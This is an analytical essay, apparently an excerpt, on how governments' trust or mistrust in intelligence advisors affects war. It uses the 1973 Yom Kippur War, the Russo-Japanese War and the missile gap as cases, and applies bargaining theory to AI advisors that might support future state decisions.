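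In spring 1973, reports indicated that Egypt would attack in mid-May. On 24 April Israel's head of military intelligence, Eli Zeira, told the government that an attack was very unlikely, according to *The Roots of the "Preconception" before the Yom Kippur War*, published by the Israeli research institute INSS. The defence minister, Moshe Dayan, and the chief of staff, David Elazar, prepared the army for war anyway, but no attack came. QOSHE's *How onetime rising star Eli Zeira's successive miscalculations cost his country* (2025) recounts that insiders praised Zeira as the one general who had stayed calm, and that Dayan and Elazar would not readily challenge him afterwards.

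Declassified testimony links the correct call in May 1973 to the failure that October. Yonah Bendman, who ran the Egypt desk, told the commission that the May call had given analysts confidence when Egyptian troops massed again (Bob, *Declassified Yom Kippur War papers reveal new insights into '73 intel units*). Zeira counted earlier drills in 1971, 1972 and May 1973, and testified that an officer who sees such a build-up for the fourth time takes it as evidence of a drill (Ginsburg, *New Yom Kippur War testimony details the failures*). On 5 October, the day before Egypt and Syria attacked, the branch still rated an attack as "low probability" and even "lower than low".

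The spring forecast was right for the wrong reason. According to QOSHE, President Sadat had intended to attack in May but agreed to wait while Syria took delivery of Soviet weapons. The Algemeiner's *Golda Meir* (2020) attributes the delay to Soviet pressure instead. On either account, Egypt did not hold back out of fear of Israel. May would have been quiet whether Egypt was deterred or only waiting, so the quiet was not evidence for the conception. Zeira's superiors could have tested it better by asking for a conditional forecast of how likely an attack was once Syria had its weapons.

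Some of this story is in dispute. *The Collapse of the Israeli Intelligence's Conception* (2013) argues from the minutes of government and general staff meetings that Israel's leaders did not think war was imminent that spring. It connects the call-up of reserves to an Independence Day parade. It also argues that the arrival of Libyan and Iraqi aircraft in Egypt in April had already undermined the conception, and that the government ordered the army to prepare for war at the end of the summer. If so, Zeira was not alone in doubting that war was near in May, and he deserved even less credit for the call. Bendman and Zeira were also explaining a disaster and had reason to make their error sound natural. Still, both say that analysts treated May as a precedent.

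Trust in the branch also shaped Israel's defence plans. Zeira had promised enough warning for the army to call up its reserves in good order. The Agranat Commission found no grounds for this promise, but the army relied on it and so had no detailed plan for its regular forces to hold both fronts alone. The warning came at about 4.30 on the morning of the attack, which was predicted for 18.00 but began four hours earlier.

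The effect on bargaining is harder to establish. INSS describes an Israeli leadership that was content with the status quo and counted on the superpowers to prevent a war. Ministers who expected no attack had little reason to offer Egypt anything it might have preferred to war. But nobody can show that Sadat would have accepted such an offer, so 1973 is better evidence that misplaced trust leads to surprise than that it leads to war.

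### Ignoring a sound warning

A ministry can lose trust in a good advisor because a warning looks like a false alarm when it prevents the attack or when the attack has not come yet. Ranking advisors by their average score on ordinary questions makes this worse, since it gives almost no credit for spotting rare dangers.

Suppose one advisor puts the chance of attack at 30% a year and another at 5%, and three years pass without an attack. The chance of three such years is 0.7³, or 34%, if the first advisor is right, and 0.95³, or 86%, if the second is. A ministry that began with no preference should now give the first advisor a 29% chance of being right. Its own forecast for next year should be 0.29 × 30% + 0.71 × 5%, or about 12%, still well above the 5% at which mobilising was worthwhile in the earlier example. A ministry that treated the three years as false alarms and dismissed the first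 advisor would stand down when it should mobilise.

A minister who hears only one forecast cannot find out that another source is better, and in 1973 some warnings never reached the people who needed them. Avraham Luntz, the head of naval intelligence, warned the navy's commander on 30 September, according to Bob. Yosef Zeira, the intelligence chief's nephew and head of a unit that ran double agents, testified that refusing to retract a dissenting view had led to dismissal from a meeting. Dayan told the commission that he had never heard an estimate that disputed the intelligence chief's.

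Shlaim (1976), in *Failures in National Intelligence Estimates*, blames this monopoly for much of the dogmatic thinking, but also says that the commission picked out the true warnings more easily than anyone could have at the time. For example, King Hussein of Jordan met secretly with the Israeli prime minister in September 1973, and people still dispute exactly what he said, according to Brookings' *Enigma*.

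INSS's *Forty-Five Years Since the Yom Kippur War* describes how Elazar, the chief of staff, put the regular army on high alert and reinforced the front lines on 5 October despite Zeira's assessment. These measures were insufficient because he and Dayan had overestimated how well the regular army could hold out until the reserves arrived. Relying on a single estimate was therefore not the only cause of the early losses.

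Ministers find it especially easy to dismiss a warning that a rival will fight, because rivals often bluff. Fearon gives an example from July 1914, when Germany was backing Austria against Serbia. On 21 July, Russia's foreign minister warned Germany's ambassador that St Petersburg would not stand for threats or armed action against Serbia. Such statements had little effect in Berlin, where the foreign secretary had written three days earlier that there was "certain to be some blustering in St. Petersburg". The warning was sincere, but Russia would also have had reason to give it if it had been bluffing.

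### Underrating the rival's advisor

A ministry is likely to underrate a rival's advisor if it tests only the rival's published models, runs them badly, or leaves out the private information and software that the rival adds. It may also assume that a rival with an older model is months behind.

Russia made a similar error in judging human intelligence officers before its 1904 war with Japan. Fearon reports that Russian leaders, like most European observers, were almost certain that Russia would win. Japan's chief of staff estimated the odds as even if Japan attacked immediately. If "almost certain" meant 90%, the two estimates added up to 140%, and a settlement would have been possible only if the two sides' combined losses from fighting were worth at least 40% of what was at stake. Russia made no real compromise over Korea or Manchuria because its leaders thought Japan would have to settle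 for less.

Japan knew more partly because its far better intelligence service had given it a clear picture of Russian strengths and weaknesses in the region. It also knew more about its own recent military reforms. Historians cannot tell how much of the disagreement came from the better intelligence alone.

Most historians who have studied the case think the Japanese government would have compromised if Russia had. But Japan could have corrected Russia's mistake only by revealing what it knew, which would have helped Russia prepare. Fearon calls such a disclosure unthinkable. A state with an excellent AI advisor has the same problem. Publishing its forecasts might persuade the rival to offer better terms, but it would also show the rival what the advisor can detect.

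### Overrating the rival's advisor: the missile gap

A state can overrate a rival's advisor by relying on selected successes, boasts, or a stand-in that evaluators built to represent the worst case, or by crediting the advisor with victories that came from military strength. The most likely result is a needless concession. In the table, A might settle for 30% of what is at stake although B would have let it keep 50%.

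Overrating how fast a rival will improve can also lead to an attack. Suppose A has a 60% chance of winning a war now but expects only 40% once the rival's advisor improves. With a cost of 5%, fighting now is worth 55% to A. If A waits, the stronger rival could push it down to 35%. The most the rival can offer to prevent an attack is to give up everything in dispute until the improvement comes. If that period accounts for a share s of the dispute's total value, waiting is worth

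s + (1 − s) × 0.35

This is less than 55% whenever s is below about 31%. If the improvement is a year away and A weights each of the next twenty years equally, s is only 5%, so no offer is enough.

Fearon attributes such a war to the rival's inability to make a binding promise, not to the shift in power alone. The rival would gladly promise not to use its new strength, but nobody could enforce the promise. The conclusion depends heavily on how much A thinks the advisor matters. If better advice would lower A's chance by two points instead of 20, waiting would be worth up to 55.4%, slightly more than fighting.

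American fears of Soviet missiles in the late 1950s are a documented case of overrating a rival, though the error concerned its weapons and not its advice. In 1957 the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental missile and used the same type of rocket to launch Sputnik. An estimate of August 1958 forecast a Soviet force of 500 such missiles, probably in 1962 and possibly in 1961, according to a CIA (1959) review. A later forecast, the State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate*, put 140 to 200 on launchers by mid-1961. Satellite photographs that year showed only a few, and President Kennedy received estimates that the missile gap was a myth, according to the CIA's *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*. Another estimate published by the State Department gives 205 to 235 operational launchers for mid-1964, so the Soviet force reached the size forecast for 1961 up to three years late.

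The CIA's *Intelligence Aspects of the "Missile Gap"* (1968) concedes that the estimates contributed to the crisis but denies that they caused it. It blames the impression that the Soviet advances of 1957 made on analysts, politicians and the public, as well as public comparisons of estimated Soviet forces with planned American ones. The agency was defending its own work, but its point about comparisons is useful because a ministry can make a similar mistake by comparing the best AI advisor its rival might have in 2028 with the one it has budgeted for itself.

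The belief in a missile gap led to no known concession and no preventive attack. The CIA's *What was the Missile Gap?* says that both the Eisenhower and Kennedy administrations struggled to make policy against what they believed was a growing Soviet advantage. RealClearHistory's *Blame Bad Numbers for ICBM Scare* (2021) argues that the scare influenced the very close presidential election of 1960 and helped set lasting patterns in the nuclear arms race. A state that overrates a rival can also respond by building up its own arms, which can alarm the rival.

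### Should a rival's readiness to fight change a state's mind?

One objection to this account is that a government can see when its opponent is ready to fight, and should ask why. *Mutual Optimism and War* (Fey and Ramsay 2007) illustrates this with a dice game. Alice and Bob each roll a die and see only their own number. If both agree to play, the higher number wins and each pays a small fee. If either declines, neither wins or pays anything.

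Rational players never play, however good their numbers look. If Alice rolls a 4 and ignores Bob's reasoning, she will want to play, because 4 beats three of his six possible numbers and loses to only two. But Bob would reason the same way and agree only with a 4 or more, so Alice's 4 can tie at best. She should therefore play only with a 5 or a 6. Bob will reach the same conclusion, so a 5 can't win either. That leaves only 6s, and two 6s always tie and cost both players the fee.

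Fey and Ramsay prove that disagreement caused by private information cannot by itself lead rational states to war if both know that fighting is wasteful, war requires both to stand firm, and either can choose a settlement instead. They count advisors' reports as part of this information. The result also holds for some kinds of irrationality, such as leaders ignoring bad news.

In the example with estimates of 60% and 45%, a little of this reasoning would be enough to make a settlement possible. If each side moves its estimate towards the other's by a fraction w of the 15-point gap, the gap shrinks to 15 − 30w points, which allows a settlement once w reaches one-sixth. A government that thinks the rival's advisor has any merit should be willing to move that far.

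Slantchev and Tarar, in *Mutual Optimism as a Rationalist Explanation of War* (2011), reply that Fey and Ramsay's proof works only because it lets either side impose peace. In one of their examples, war is worth 25% to each state, and the only available settlement gives one state 80% and the other 20%. The state offered 20% would rather fight, but in Fey and Ramsay's game it can't, because the other chooses to negotiate. In a real crisis, a dissatisfied state can attack.

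Slantchev and Tarar use a different model, in which one state makes an offer and the other accepts it or fights. Suppose A does not know whether B's advisor is good. B would win a war 60% of the time with a good advisor and 40% with a poor one, and war costs each side 5%. B will therefore accept 55% if its advisor is good and 35% if it is poor. A can offer 55%, which guarantees peace and leaves A with 45%. Or it can offer 35%. That leaves A with 65% if B's advisor is poor, but leads to a war worth 35% to A if the advisor is good. If q is the chance that the advisor is good, the low offer is worth

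0.65 − 0.30q

which is more than 45% whenever q is below two-thirds. A rational government will knowingly run a risk of war of up to 67% to get better terms.

A small error in judging B's advisor can therefore make war much more likely. Suppose the evidence supports a q of 70%, but A's analysts tested an outdated public model and estimated q at 60%. A then makes the low offer, which reduces its average payoff only from 45% to 44% but raises the chance of war from zero to 70%.

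A cannot simply learn the truth from B's threats, because in a crisis a state with a poor advisor may threaten war in the hope of a better offer. By contrast, players in the dice game gain nothing by pretending to have a good number, because the other player can decline without losing anything. Slantchev and Tarar argue that only actions that carry a real risk of war, such as mobilising troops, distinguish strong states from bluffing ones.

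Fey and Ramsay also object that once B rejects the low offer, A knows that B is strong and would want to raise the offer. That is true if B has only two possible strengths. Slantchev and Tarar show that with three, A may still think B is probably only moderately strong, and so make another offer that is too low.

The dispute over whether mutual optimism causes war is partly about words. *Mutual Optimism and Choosing to Fight* (Fey and Ramsay 2011) argues that when either side can start a war, optimism on both sides is neither always necessary nor sufficient for one. In Slantchev and Tarar's simplest model, war happens exactly when both sides are optimistic. That model is closer to most crises, in which one side can attack without the other's agreement, as Egypt attacked Israel in 1973. Fey and Ramsay are still right that a rival's readiness to fight is evidence, and a ministry that ignores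 it loses information about the rival's advisor.

Both sides of the dispute mostly assume that states would agree if they had the same information. AI advisors may break this assumption, because two models with different training could give different odds from the same facts. Fey and Ramsay accept that war may become possible when states' initial beliefs differ for reasons other than information. States could not remove such a disagreement by sharing everything they know.

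### Would similar advisors make war less likely?

The bargaining range depends on the gap between the two governments' estimates of who would win a war, not on whether either estimate is right. If both governments used the same model and it wrongly gave A a 70% chance of winning instead of 50%, they would settle with A getting around 70% of what was in dispute. The settlement would be unfair to B, but there would be no war until one of them discovered the mistake.

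The table assumes that each side's estimate follows a bell curve centered on the truth, with a standard deviation of 10 points, and that war costs each side 5%. The correlation measures how closely the two sides' errors match.

| Correlation between the two sides' errors | Chance that no settlement suits both | Chance that their average estimate is off by more than 10 points |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24% | 16% |
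| 0.8 | 6% | 29% |
| 1 | 0% | 32% |

Similar models would make disagreement rarer and shared mistakes more common. That helps when the main danger is a war over who is stronger, but it hurts when both sides share a mistake about the cost of war. If one model leads both governments to expect a war to cost 1% when it would really cost 5%, a three-point disagreement about their chances of winning is enough to remove the bargaining range.

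The errors must also favor the same side. Suppose two governments use copies of one model that tends to favor whoever is asking. A's copy gives A a 60% chance of victory and B's copy gives B 55%, the same disagreement that removed the bargaining range in the first example. A ministry can check for this by giving its advisor the same facts twice, once as A's advisor and once as B's, and adding A's chance of victory from the first answer to B's from the second. A total well above 100% means the model favors its user.

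Agreement between governments can also hide that only one of them has done the analysis. The Cairo Review's *Israel and the United States Did Not See the 1973 War Coming* says that Washington accepted Israel's assessments that war was unlikely, so its agreement added little evidence. Before 1961, by contrast, British analysts had much the same raw material on Soviet missiles as the Americans but started from different assumptions, and they estimated the intercontinental missiles more accurately.

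A shared benchmark, with hidden questions and neutral judges, could reduce disagreement about how good the advisors are. It would work best for states that want to deter a rival by showing what their advisor can do. A state planning a surprise could deliberately score badly, and one with a weak advisor could refuse to take part, citing secrecy. Fearon's analysis of diplomatic messages suggests that a rival should believe only results that are hard to fake.

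No published study seems to have tested whether AI advisors widen or narrow the disagreement between opposing governments about who would win a war. Payne's nuclear game and the other wargames measure what models do and how well they predict an opponent's next move, but they do not compare the two sides' estimates of their chances of winning or offer a range of settlements to choose from. The claims here about AI therefore rest on bargaining theory and on cases with human advisors. Researchers could test the question cheaply by giving two models the opposing sides' private briefings, asking each for its side's chance of winning and the smallest share it would accept in a settlement, and varying how much each knows about the other's record.
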